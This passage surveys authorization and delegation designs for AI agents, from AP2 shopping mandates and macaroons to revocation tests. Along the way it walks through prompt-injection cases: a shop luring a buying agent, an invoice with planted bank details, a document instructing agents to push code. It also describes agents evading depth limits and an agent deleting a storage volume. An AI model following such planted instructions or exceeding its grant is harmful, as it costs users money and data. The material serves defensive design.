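A dishonest shop could also describe the spikes as ideal for marathons to get the agent to buy them. With a mandate for one purchase, Leila can lose at most $149.99. If she had allowed one purchase a month for a year and set no total budget, she could lose $1,799.88.

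### Limits a machine can check

Software can check an amount, payee, stock number, quantity or expiry date from the documents it receives. To check a limit on frequency or total spending, it also needs a record of earlier purchases.

A mandate can only partly ensure that the shoes are returnable. AP2's sample checkout includes a returns policy, and the protocol allows new kinds of limit if someone defines their fields and how to evaluate them, so a mandate could require 30-day returns. The software would check that the shop promises this, but Leila would still depend on the shop to keep its promise.

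Other limits need interpretation. In one of AP2's examples, a buyer tells an agent to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to interpret. For "close to the main stage", the agent can list seating blocks for the buyer to correct before she signs. It can also wait until it finds two seats and then ask her to sign for those, but they may sell out first.

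AP2 requires ordinary code for every check, so a language model can't judge at the time of purchase whether the seats are close enough. A company that doesn't recognise a limit must treat the check as failed, and the buyer can then return to approve the exact purchase. This is a sensible default, because the buyer is the best judge of what she meant.

### Two designs for other kinds of work

AP2 protects shops and banks from an agent they have no reason to trust. The Delegation Receipt Protocol deals more with the risk that the operator, the company that builds and runs the agent, could rewrite the agent's instructions after a user has approved them.

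*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), an Internet-Draft, has the user sign a list of allowed and forbidden operations, each tied to a named resource. The agent may perform only the operations the list allows. Prohibitions override permissions, which Racioppi's published rule does not ensure. The draft bans natural language from both the permissions and the prohibitions. The user also signs a time window and a hash of the operator's instructions.

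The receipt can optionally include a commitment to the model's state, which is a fingerprint of the model's identity, version, standing instructions and settings. If it does, the user has to authorise the agent again whenever the provider updates the model, and the check should fail if the operator secretly substitutes another model.

No action may start until a public log has recorded the signed receipt. Nelson uses the log's timestamp as the start of the permission because a user's or operator's clock could be wrong.

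Nelson's claim that the log makes any departure from the approved instructions provable seems too strong. The hash reveals a change only if the verifier sees the instructions the agent is actually using, and an operator could show inspectors the approved text while running a different one. The model fingerprint has the same weakness unless tamper-resistant hardware takes the measurement, which the draft permits but doesn't require. Users also have to read and understand the operator's instructions before they sign.

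For an action outside the list, the user can sign a micro-receipt for that action alone. Under the June revision, the verifier signals that a receipt is due for renewal during the last 300 seconds before it expires, but software may not block an action for that reason alone. A receipt can also record the user's roles in an organisation. If those roles change, the default is to allow the action and flag the change. An agent could then keep acting on Nadia Rahman's authority as finance controller after she moved to procurement, so a firm would do better to choose the stricter setting.

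Nelson also proposes a rehearsal in which the agent attempts the task without access to anything real while software records what it tries to use. The user then approves permissions based on that record. This should produce a better list of permissions than guesswork, but a rehearsal can't include a malicious web page that the agent encounters later.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) addresses the problem of credentials that an agent can find and misuse, such as the token at PocketOS. In its design, a separate program keeps a different key for each service in secure hardware, and the agent can only ask that program to sign. A person uses a passkey to sign a mandate that lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need separate approval, and an expiry date.

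Each signed request contains two flags, mb and ha. The mb flag means the action is within the mandate, and the ha flag means a human approved this exact action. When ha is set, the request also includes that person's passkey signature over the action. The service doesn't have to trust the flags, because it compares the action with its registered copy of the mandate and verifies the human signature where one is necessary.

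If Railway had supported this, it could have seen that PocketOS's agent had permission to manage domains and that no human had approved the deletion of a volume. But Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no measurements. Malicious software on the same computer can't copy the keys but can ask the program to sign, and an attacker with administrator rights can bypass the check that should refuse such requests. Ganesan also leaves open whether people will read the approval requests.

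| | AP2 | Delegation Receipt Protocol | Agent Authenticator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs the range | The buyer, or the agent's provider on her behalf | The user | A named person, with a passkey |
| What the range covers | Goods, shops, amounts, dates and repeat purchases | Operations, resources, dates, operator's instructions and optionally the model | Services, actions, expiry and how well hardware protects the key |
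| Who checks each action | Shop and payment companies | The agent, before it acts | The signing program, then the service |
| How a person approves one exact action | Signs the closed mandates | Signs a micro-receipt | Signs that action with a passkey |

The third row matters most if the agent or its operator is dishonest. In AP2 and Agent Authenticator, the company that performs the action checks the mandate itself.

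### When to ask for a fresh signature

Asking Leila to sign each purchase takes her time, and she may miss a bargain while the agent waits. If she signs a range, she will sometimes get things she doesn't want. Let *p* be the share of purchases within the range that she would reject, *L* the loss she can't recover from one of them, *d* the chance that she notices a bad purchase when asked, and *c* the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

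*d* · *p* · *L* > *c*.

Suppose that *p* is 10 per cent, *d* is 80 per cent and an interruption costs her $2. For $148 shoes that she can't return, asking saves $11.84 on average, so the agent should ask. If she can return them for $10 postage, asking saves only 80 cents. Frequent requests also reduce *d*. If *d* fell to 14 per cent, about the refusal rate in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, asking about the non-returnable pair would save $2.07, barely more than the $2 interruption.

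An agent can't be trusted to estimate *p*, because text that persuades it to buy the spikes may also persuade it that Leila will like them. The rule for when to ask her should be part of what she signs, and it should depend on facts that ordinary code can check, such as a final sale, a payee she has never used or a change to the agent's model since she signed. Ganesan's mandates list the actions that need fresh approval, but none of AP2's standard limits requires a shop or bank to ask the buyer first.

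AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandates last an hour. Leila's has to last 14 days, and an attacker who takes over her agent during that time can spend up to her limit. She could avoid this by having the agent watch the price without a mandate and send the exact purchase to her phone when the price falls. That works better for shoes that stay on sale all weekend, but a mandate signed in advance is more useful for concert tickets that may sell out before she sees the message.

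## Delegation chains that can only narrow authority

Leila gave her mandate to a single shopping agent, which might hand parts of the job to other agents, such as one that compares prices and one that pays. Each would need some of her authority, but none should have more than the agent that appointed it. A design from 2014 enforces this limit with a short calculation and needs no central record of who appointed whom.

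### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token, called a macaroon, that carries a list of restrictions, called caveats. The service that issued the macaroon accepts a request only if every caveat holds. Anyone who has a macaroon can add a caveat and pass the result on without contacting the issuer, but nobody can remove a caveat.

The design relies on HMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key as well as a message. Nobody can compute the output without the key or recover the key from the output.

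Suppose the payment service issues a macaroon to the office manager. She passes a narrower one to a coordinating agent, which passes a still narrower one to a helper that pays the printer.

| Holder | Largest payment | Expiry | Remaining depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager | £5,000 | Friday 17:00 | 2 |
| Coordinating agent | £2,000 | Thursday 17:00 | 1 |
| Helper | £1,840 | Thursday 12:00 | 0 |

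The remaining depth is the number of further delegations that may follow. Each row of the table becomes one caveat, *c*₁, *c*₂ or *c*₃. The service keeps a secret root key *K* and gives the macaroon a public identifier, *id*. The calculation runs:

σ₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, *c*₁)

σ₂ = HMAC(σ₁, *c*₂)

σ₃ = HMAC(σ₂, *c*₃)

The service computes the first two values and gives *id*, *c*₁ and σ₁ to the manager. Her software uses σ₁ as the key for the next caveat and gives *id*, both caveats and σ₂ to the coordinator. The coordinator does the same for the helper. Each holder receives only the latest value of σ.

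To escape its £1,840 limit, the helper would have to present the first two caveats with σ₂, which it never received. It has only σ₃, and getting σ₂ from that would mean recovering an HMAC key from the output. It can add a fourth caveat with a £5,000 limit, but the payment must still satisfy the third.

When the helper asks to pay £1,840 on Thursday at 10:00, the payment service makes four checks:

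1. It uses *id* to find *K*.
2. It recomputes the values from σ₀ to σ₃ and compares the last with the one the helper sent.
3. It tests the amount and the time against all three caveats.
4. It confirms that the remaining depth falls by at least one at each step and never goes below zero.

The fourth check is the firm's own addition, since Birgisson and colleagues leave the meaning of most caveats to each service.

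A caveat can also require confirmation from a third party. For example, the coordinator could require the finance controller's approval service to confirm each payment by issuing a second macaroon. The helper's software would bind the two macaroons together mathematically before sending them, so that a dishonest recipient couldn't reuse the confirmation with a macaroon of its own.

Only a holder of the root key can check a macaroon, and anyone with that key can forge one, so the issuer can't share the key. A helper at another company therefore can't tell whether its macaroon is genuine until it tries to use it.

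The other weakness is that a token permits anything its caveats don't rule out. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only storage service that later adds a delete command. Its older macaroons may have no caveat about operations, because reading was the only operation when they were issued, so they would now permit deletion too. The service has to refuse the new command unless a macaroon was issued with it in mind.

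### The rule in general

Let *Pᵢ* be the permissions at step *i* of a chain, *eᵢ* the expiry time and *dᵢ* the remaining depth. The chain narrows authority if, at every step,

*Pᵢ*₊₁ ⊆ *Pᵢ*, *eᵢ*₊₁ ≤ *eᵢ* and 0 ≤ *dᵢ*₊₁ ≤ *dᵢ* − 1.

The last agent's permissions therefore lie within those of the first holder, however long the chain is. The third condition also limits the chain's length. For example, a holder with a remaining depth of 2 can have at most two further steps below it.

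A verifier can enforce the condition on permissions in two ways. It can compare each grant with the one before and reject the chain if any grant is wider. Or it can test the request against every grant, so that the last agent's effective permissions are

*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *Pₙ*.

An intersection can't be larger than any of its parts, so a grant that is too wide has no effect. Macaroons work this way. In his slides, Madden (2024) gives the example of expiry times, where the earliest one in the token applies.

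The second method avoids having to decide which of two scopes is narrower, which can be difficult. A limit of £2,000 is narrower than one of £5,000, but permission to edit a budget is neither narrower nor wider than permission to delete a draft. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that a system can compare scopes only if someone has defined an order for them, and that the order differs between fields.

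A depth limit restricts how long a delegation chain can get, but not how many delegates each member can appoint. The coordinator, with a remaining depth of 1, could still appoint a thousand helpers, whose combined payments might far exceed what anyone intended.

The limit is also easier to get around than the other two. A macaroon works for whoever presents it, so the helper can send a copy to a fourth agent without adding a caveat, and the payment service will still receive a valid chain of three. To prevent this, each grant can include the next agent's public key, as AP2's open mandates do. Even then, the helper could sign requests on the fourth agent's behalf, and the service would receive only the helper's signature. A remaining depth of zero bans further delegation, so it may lead to the credential sharing that Bucci and colleagues warned about.

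### Asking a server at each step

OAuth handles delegation through a central authorisation server. RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020, defines the procedure, which is called token exchange. If the coordinator passes its token to the helper, the helper sends the server that token and another that identifies the helper, and names the service it intends to use. The server's policy determines whether it issues the helper a new token or refuses, and whether any new token is narrower than the coordinator's.

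The new token's main fields identify the office manager as the person whose authority is in use. A field called "act", short for actor, identifies the helper as the party now acting for her, and a second "act" field nested inside the first can identify the coordinator.

The standard restricts how the payment service may use these names. The service must decide on access using only the token's main fields and the current actor, so it may record that the coordinator was involved but may not refuse the payment for that reason. This restriction is partly justified because the coordinator has not signed its own step, which leaves the payment service with only the server's record of its involvement. A firm that distrusts a particular coordinator has to make the server refuse the exchange.

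Several proposals, all still Internet-Drafts, would give the delegation chain a larger role. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) object that the standard doesn't define how to preserve or validate the path from one exchange to the next. Their June revision proposes six ways to record that path. Some disclose the whole chain, and others disclose only part of it or the current actor. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to name actors across different kinds of OAuth token.

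A third approach is to build the chain from ordinary digital signatures, with each agent signing the grant it makes.

| | Token exchange | Macaroon | Chain of signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an agent needs in order to delegate | The authorisation server | Its own macaroon | Its own token and signing key |
| Who can check the result | Any service that trusts the server | The issuer | Anyone who trusts the first signer's public key |
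| Who decides how narrow the grant is | The server | The delegating agent | The delegating agent |
| When the firm can learn of a new delegate | Before the delegate acts | When the delegate first makes a request | When the delegate first makes a request |

The central server has strong advantages for payments inside one firm. It can refuse to issue a token to an unknown agent, confirm that the finance controller still has her post and keep a complete list of delegates. But every new delegation has to wait for the server, and no agent can delegate if the server fails. Two companies with separate servers must also agree in advance to trust each other's tokens.

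Offline delegation suits a coordinator that creates helpers that run for only a few seconds, or one that works with agents at several companies. It also lets a coordinator give a helper less authority than the server's policy would allow. But the firm cannot object before the helper starts work.

Madden's slides describe a way for agents to delegate without asking anyone while the firm still sees every use of a token, though not every delegation. An OAuth server issues the token as a macaroon, agents add caveats to it, and the service that receives a request has the server check the token with all its caveats. Madden also lists reasons to avoid macaroons, chiefly that they have no formal standard and that developers don't much like the software library most of them use.

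Speed used to be a reason to prefer macaroons to public-key signatures. In the 2014 tests, computing one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while computing one RSA signature, a common public-key type, took 458. The difference hardly matters for an agent that spends seconds waiting for a language model.

### AIP and its tests

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds a chain of signatures for agents and works with both MCP and Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to one another. Its cryptography comes from Biscuit, an existing token format that lets holders add signed blocks of restrictions.

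In Prakash's example, the system of a person who wants some research done signs a first block that permits searching and emailing, with a budget of $5, a maximum depth of 3 and a life of 30 minutes. The coordinating agent adds a second block, signed with its own key, that names a research agent, removes the permission to email, cuts the budget to $1 and gives the purpose as a query about climate policy trends. The search tool verifies both signatures and the limits before returning results. The research agent can then add a last block with its costs and a hash of its result, but these are its own claims unless somebody else checks and signs them.

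Prakash tested six kinds of attack, 100 times each:

| Attack | AIP | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the grant | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegating beyond the maximum depth | Rejected | Accepted |
| Presenting an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Signing with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegating without a stated purpose | Rejected | Accepted |
| Altering the token | Rejected | Rejected |

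The paper reports this as 600 rejections in 600 attempts. That is closer to six passed tests, because software that applies a fixed rule will normally give the same answer each time a test is repeated. The ordinary token was also bound to fail two of the six, since it has no depth limit and no field for a purpose. AIP requires only that the purpose isn't blank, so an agent could write "task" and meet the requirement.

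The timing results are more useful. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to a job that took about 2.75 seconds. Even with five delegations, a token was smaller than 2.5 kilobytes. These figures come from a single computer, but they are good evidence that signed chains are fast enough for agents. Prakash leaves a comparison with an OAuth server for later work. Prakash also overstates one objection to OAuth by writing that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain, although nested "act" fields can provide one.

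An AIP token is more like a short mandate than an authorization receipt, which covers one call. The block for the research agent permits any search within the budget until the token expires, and Prakash acknowledges that someone who captures a token can replay it during that time. The budget is a ceiling for one token, and AIP doesn't keep a running total. Prakash nevertheless calls the tokens "invocation-bound", and Zhou and Zhang describe AIP as binding authority to specific invocations, which suggests one token for each call.

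Prakash also posted a specification, *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (2026), as an Internet-Draft on 27 March. It is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed, and the first version was due to expire on 28 September. The name is confusing because unrelated drafts use it too. Cao and Arango Gutierrez (2026) published *Agent Identity Protocol* in the same month. Singla posted another draft with the IETF that combines delegation chains with decentralised identifiers, a kind of identity that needs no central provider. Fane (2026) added a prefix to the name in *OpenA2A AIP* to tell the drafts apart. Prakash's test results don't apply to any of these three.

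### HDP records the chain

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) has the more modest aim of letting anyone who receives an instruction from an agent trace it back to a person (Dalugoda, 2026). Dalugoda works for Helixar, which develops the protocol.

A person's authorisation becomes a signed token that states their intention in ordinary language, the type of data involved and, if they wish, the permitted tools and the maximum number of hops. Each agent that passes the task on adds a hop with its name, the time and a summary of what it plans to do. If *R* is the signature on the original authorisation and *hⱼ* is hop *j* with its signature, then the signature on hop *n* is

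*sₙ* = Sign(key, [*R*, *h*₁, …, *hₙ*₋₁, new hop]).

Each signature covers everything before it, so changing an early hop invalidates all the later ones. A verifier needs only the issuer's public key, the current time and the current session number. It makes seven checks, in this order: the protocol version, the expiry time, the original signature, gaps in the hop numbering, the signature on each hop, the maximum number of hops and the session.

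In version 0.1, the issuer's key signs every hop, so the signature on the helper's hop shows that the issuer recorded it, but not that the helper produced it. If a firm gives every agent a copy of the issuer's key, any agent can forge a new authorisation from a human. If the agents instead ask the issuer to sign each hop, they can check a chain offline but must contact the issuer to extend it. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in version 0.2.

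HDP also seems to let a holder hide the latest hop. Every earlier signature remains in the token, so an agent can delete the last hop and present a shorter chain that still passes all seven checks. This could bring an overlong chain back under the maximum length. Macaroons don't have this problem, because a holder never receives the previous value of σ.

HDP does not narrow authority as the chain grows. A hop has no limits of its own, and the protocol records what the person authorised but does not enforce it. A firm could still use the record to investigate a bad payment if the agents described their actions honestly. Dalugoda estimates that checking ten hops takes less than two milliseconds, but reports no experiments.

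### Permissions that follow a live graph

Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, do without a chain inside a token. They keep delegations in a graph, a set of links between people, agents and resources, and a server consults it at every request. They distinguish six types of delegation:

- full, in which the agent may do whatever the person may do
- scoped, which covers only some actions or resources
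- conditional, which holds only in certain circumstances, such as on the company's network
- temporal, which has a start or end time
- depth-bounded, which allows at most *K* onward delegations, or none if *K* is 0
- group, which requires approval from *n* of *m* people.

In the main example, Alice is allowed to read a project's documents. She delegates to an agent called Planner, which delegates to another called DocReader. The server lets DocReader open a design document only if a chain of valid delegations leads to it from a person who is allowed to read the document, and DocReader has an active session in the part of the organisation that the document belongs to.

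Ibrahim and Li prove that an agent can gain access only if some person has the same access and both conditions hold. This prevents an agent from exceeding the access of everyone it works for, but it is weaker than requiring each delegation to be no wider than the last. Suppose Alice may read files in both the web and finance departments. Planner has a session only in web, but it appoints a second agent that gets a session in finance. The second agent can now read finance files that Planner can't. The basic delegation link also doesn't specify which permission it covers, so a firm that wants DocReader to read but not edit would have to add a condition.

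The core model, proof and tests do not cover depth limits or group approval. The researchers suggest handling a small depth limit with a separate relation for each level. For group approval, they suggest that trusted software confirm the *n* approvals before adding the delegation to the graph.

The tests measured speed on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest case, with about 786,000 links, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds, about 1.3 times as long as without agents. The mean check time was 2.2 times as long, so some checks were much slower. Only the runs with agents included updates to the graph, which may account for part of the difference.

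### A valid chain can still do harm

All these designs depend on a first grant, and none can detect whether it was too broad. If PocketOS's agent had derived a narrower token for each of its helpers, each helper would have held part of the authority of a token that could delete everything on the account. Bucci and colleagues say the most common failure in setting limits is granting too much permission at the start, though they give no figures. Software that chooses the first grant may also get it wrong. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that select an agent's permissions by how closely they match the wording of the task. One of them, CAPMAS, then uses macaroons to stop later agents from exceeding that selection, but this doesn't correct a selection that included a permission the task didn't need.

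Limits also have no effect on a service that doesn't check them. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic that found no authentication on any of the roughly 2,000 MCP servers it examined.

An agent can also misuse authority without exceeding it. If the helper may pay the printer up to £1,840, it can pay a forged invoice for that amount with valid signatures and without exceeding any limit. Prakash states that AIP does not protect against such misuse, including collusion among several agents acting within their limits.

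An honest agent can do the same damage if someone tricks it into using its authority for them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by Norm Hardy. In Hardy's case, a compiler had permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission had the compiler save output there under the billing file's name, which overwrote the billing records.

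The firm's coordinating agent could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the coordinator has a second helper that reads invoices but cannot make payments. The helper reads an invoice with a planted change of bank details and reports the new account number as genuine. The coordinator then pays £1,840 into the thief's account. The helper stayed within its grant, the payment was below the coordinator's limit, and the thief never needed a token. Bucci and colleagues call this "confused deputy 2.0" because the attack works through the meaning of a text and breaks no access rule.

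Ibrahim and Li consider a similar attack. The design document contains an instruction to push the project's code to production. DocReader can't follow it if its delegation covers only reading, which is a benefit of narrow grants. But Planner may have appointed a coding agent that can push code. If DocReader repeats the instruction in its summary and Planner passes it on as part of the task, the coding agent can carry it out with valid authority.

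The traditional remedy is to make whoever asks for an action supply the authority for it. Under this rule, Hardy's compiler would have used the user's permission to open the output file, and the system would have refused. This also works when one agent asks another for a payment, because a helper with no payment authority has none to send with the request. It works less well when the helper only supplies information, because the coordinator is supposed to act on what its helpers report and uses its own authority to do so.

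A narrower grant can close this gap in some cases. If the coordinator's caveat includes the printer's account number, taken from the supplier file before any agent reads the invoice, the payment service will refuse to send money to any other account. If the printer really did change banks, payments to the new account would also fail until someone confirmed the change and issued a new grant.

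## Withdrawing authority and adding it up

Several agents can overspend together while each stays within its own grant. Suppose a coordinating agent may spend $1,000 and gives each of two helpers a limit of $600. Both limits are lower than the coordinator's, so both delegation chains pass every check that authority narrows at each step, yet the helpers can spend $1,200 between them. The payment service can prevent this only if it counts both helpers' payments against the original $1,000.

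The number of agents can grow even faster. If each agent may appoint five others and the first has a remaining depth of 3, it can have 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 agents below it. With a $100 limit each, they could spend $15,500 in total. One more level would add 625 agents.

Permissions from different people can also combine. Suppose the finance controller lets a reporting agent read the company's ledgers, and the head of marketing lets the same agent email customers. The agent can now email the ledgers to a customer. Neither manager meant to allow that, and neither could have noticed it by rereading the grant they signed.

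### Reserving part of a shared limit

The coordinator could avoid overspending by giving each helper $500. This needs no shared record, so it works even for agents that delegate offline. But a helper that needed $600 would have to stop, even if the other had spent nothing.

A shared count is more flexible, provided that two payments can't use the same money. In the Authority Protocol, Blackburn and colleagues have a ledger reserve the amount before a payment can go ahead. Let *L* be the limit, *s* the amount already spent and *r* the amount reserved for payments in progress. The ledger should accept a new payment of *a* only if

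*s* + *r* + *a* ≤ *L*,

and add *a* to *r* in the same atomic step. With the helpers' $1,000, the first request for $600 passes and the second fails. The second helper can still ask for $400.

In the protocol's worked example, a procurement agent may spend $25,000 a month with approved vendors. When it has $5,000 left, two $4,000 proposals arrive together. The ledger processes them one at a time, so one succeeds and the other fails.

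A reservation lasts until the payment goes through, somebody cancels it or it expires. If the payment needs human approval, the ledger holds the money while the approvers decide, so a slow approver can hold up the agent's other payments. After a timeout, the ledger should keep the money reserved until the service confirms whether the payment went through. Otherwise, a payment that went through would no longer count against the limit.

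The ledger works only if every payment that counts towards a limit goes through it and the limit applies to the whole budget, not to each grant separately. If Rahman and her deputy each let an agent spend $1,000 from the same $1,000 budget, a ledger that counts each grant separately will allow $2,000. Neither the ledger nor the rest of the protocol has published measurements.

A firm could limit the number of agents in the same way. It might allow 20 delegates under one grant and have a server reserve a place for each one before registering it. However, a coordinator could then no longer appoint helpers offline.

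### Checking what has already happened

A spending limit doesn't stop the reporting agent from emailing the ledgers, because it is allowed both to read them and to send email. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes checking each request against what has already happened in the session. A gateway between the agents and their tools keeps the history, so the language model can't alter it. The firm lists forbidden combinations, such as reading confidential data and sending messages outside the company. Once an agent has read the ledgers, the gateway blocks it from sending messages outside the company for the rest of the session.

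Muruaga describes the scope of an agent's authority as *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*), where *R* is the set of resources, *A* the kinds of action, *D* the classes of data and *X* the forbidden pairs of actions. When an agent with scope *S*₁ delegates to a role with scope *S*₂, the delegate's scope is

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

Permissions can only shrink along the chain, and prohibitions accumulate. The history covers the whole session, so the gateway also catches cases where one helper reads the ledgers and another sends them. Some thefts avoid every forbidden pair of actions, for example by reading a file, writing a copy elsewhere and sending the copy to a colleague. Muruaga handles these with forbidden sequences of three or more actions.

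If a forbidden outcome requires a pair of actions on the list, the gateway prevents it by refusing the later action, because the earlier one is already in the history. This proof assumes that the list covers every forbidden outcome, that it stays fixed during the session, and that the gateway decides on requests one at a time. If two helpers asked at the same instant to read and to send, and the gateway compared both requests with an empty history, both would pass. The two $4,000 proposals could have passed in the same way if the ledger had checked both before recording either.

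Muruaga also gives each session a budget that caps such things as irreversible actions and potential damage. A delegate's usage count starts at its delegator's current total. For example, under a $1,000 spending limit, a helper appointed after the coordinator had spent $300 would have at most $700 left. But the budget proof covers only a single chain. Two helpers appointed at the same moment would start from the same total, so the firm still needs one running count for both.

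Muruaga tested the design on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two public collections of attacks on agents. For the AgentDojo tests, he inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate call, so the results don't depend on whether the model would have resisted.

| Attack | Succeeded without the gateway | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: data theft, with one pair missing from the list | 100% | 39.9% |
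| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out, four domains | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The zeros are less impressive than they look, because Muruaga wrote the lists for these domains and a fixed rule blocks whatever it covers. The 39.9 per cent is more informative because it shows how much damage one omission can do. Most of the direct harm got through because it needed only one permitted action. The falls in destruction and manipulation came from a separate check that compares each action with the task the user declared at the start.

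The gateway also obstructed legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, agents completed the user's task 8.6 percentage points less often when a simulated human could approve sensitive actions, and 13.9 points less often when the gateway refused those actions outright. The declared task can also lift a ban on a pair of actions. If a user asks for a confidential report by email, the agent needs to read files and send email, but it could then send the wrong file.

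Muruaga has no data from production systems, and the history covers only one session. If Rahman's work and the marketing work run in separate sessions and the reporting agent keeps notes between them, the gateway will not connect the reading with the email.

### Whose limits apply

Blackburn and colleagues write that effective authority is the intersection of all the constraints that apply, "never their union". This rule is right for limits, but it can't apply to separate grants. Rahman granted only reading and the head of marketing granted only email, so intersecting their grants would leave the agent unable to do anything for either of them.

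*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes hard boundaries from preferences. An action must lie within the hard boundaries of every party that binds the agent, so one party's ban is enough to rule it out. When preferences conflict, the agent must follow an explicit rule rather than quietly average them.

The reporting agent's authority can then be written as

(*G*₁ ∪ *G*₂) ∩ *B*₁ ∩ *B*₂,

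where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the two managers' grants, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ contain the actions that each manager's hard boundaries leave open. If Rahman forbids the ledgers to leave the company, her ban applies even while the agent works for marketing. But she has to think of writing it, and she may not know that marketing has given the agent anything. A safer default would let information go only where the grant used to read it allows.

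### Withdrawing one link

When several people have given an agent authority, one of them may withdraw while the others don't. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out which agents should then lose access. Suppose a purchasing agent and a billing agent both delegate to a checking agent, which verifies supplier details. The checking agent delegates to a lookup agent, which finds bank accounts. The firm has authorised the purchasing and billing agents directly:

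firm → purchasing → checking → lookup

firm → billing → checking → lookup

Let *G* be the graph of delegations and reach(*G*) the set of agents that at least one unbroken path connects to the firm. If the firm withdraws a set of links *R*, the agents that should lose access are

*T*(*R*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ *R*),

which means everyone who had a path before the withdrawal and has none afterwards.

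| Withdrawn link | Agents a simple cascade stops | Agents VERA stops |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing → checking | Checking, lookup | None |
| Billing → checking | Checking, lookup | None |
| Both together | Checking, lookup | Checking, lookup |

A simple cascade stops every agent below the withdrawn link. If the purchasing agent's authority is withdrawn only because its project is finished, the cascade would also stop the checking agent and needlessly interrupt the billing work. VERA keeps the checking agent running because the billing agent still authorizes it.

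Programmers can easily get the last row wrong. If software calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately on the original graph, it finds no agent to stop in either case, so the combined result is also nobody, although the checking agent no longer has a valid path. Liu and colleagues tried 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals on random graphs, and this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of cases. They designed those graphs to contain many shared agents, so the rate in a real firm could be quite different.

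The researchers also ran workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building systems of several agents. In 320 withdrawals where the agent had another delegator, VERA kept the agent every time and the cascade stopped it every time. Those results follow from the definitions, and many were repeats of the same case. A more interesting result is that 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input contained an agent with more than one delegator. The researchers chose the workflows, but such agents don't seem unusual. A method that used only one organisation's records missed affected agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed into another organisation.

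Under VERA's rule, though, an agent can keep authority without a manager noticing. Suppose the purchasing manager withdraws because the checking agent leaked supplier data. This cuts the only link that purchasing controls, but the agent still has access through billing. The firm should revoke the agent itself, and Liu and colleagues likewise consider broader revocation appropriate when someone's key is compromised. VERA can supply a surviving path for each agent that keeps its access. Software should show that path to the manager, who might otherwise assume that the agent has stopped.

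The remaining path may also grant less authority. If purchasing allowed payments of $5,000 and billing only $500, the checking agent's limit should drop to $500 when purchasing withdraws. Checking only whether the agent is still active would miss this change. Liu and colleagues say that path-dependent authority needs a different calculation, as does a quorum, where losing one of two required approvals should stop the agent.

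### When a withdrawal takes effect

VERA determines who should lose access but leaves delivery of the news to other software. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when delivery fails partway. In their system, each gateway checks agents' calls with its own stored copy of their permissions. They divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
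2. The issuer's software queues a message about it.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway blocks the agent and confirms this.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period.

In the main test, two receivers each passed messages to four gateways. The researchers cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways, then revoked an agent's access. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation message, so the issuer had good reason to think it had been delivered. Of 225 calls made with the revoked authority, 112 went through and changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions on each of two separate deployments. When the connection was working, no such calls went through.

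About half the calls succeeded because the cut-off gateways handled about half of them, so the figure comes from one staged fault and is not an incident rate. Another test used a live agent that chose its own next step. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls and the gateways refused them all. When it did not reach them, the gateways allowed 344 calls, and 145 changes to files or databases followed. The two call totals can't be compared as rates because an agent tends to give up after a refusal. The agent succeeded in only 4 of the 60 test runs, so most of this activity came from tasks that were going badly.

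A gateway can also miss a revocation that the issuer has recorded as delivered. In one test, a receiver that polled the issuer for messages received the revocation correctly. But polling can't recover a message already acknowledged through another route, because the issuer no longer lists it as pending. In a simulation that suppressed 20 per cent of deliveries, an independent repair route cut the calls wrongly allowed from about 51 per gateway with log polling to fewer than one, and used about eight messages per gateway. At 50 per cent suppression it needed 9.5 messages, above the limit of 8.1 that Liu and colleagues had set in advance.

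An administrator should therefore wait for confirmation from every gateway before calling a revocation complete. The researchers' monitoring software does this for a fixed list of gateways and also checks the files and databases themselves. It can't confirm revocation at a gateway that isn't on the list. If a forbidden action has already happened, a late confirmation doesn't erase it from the record.

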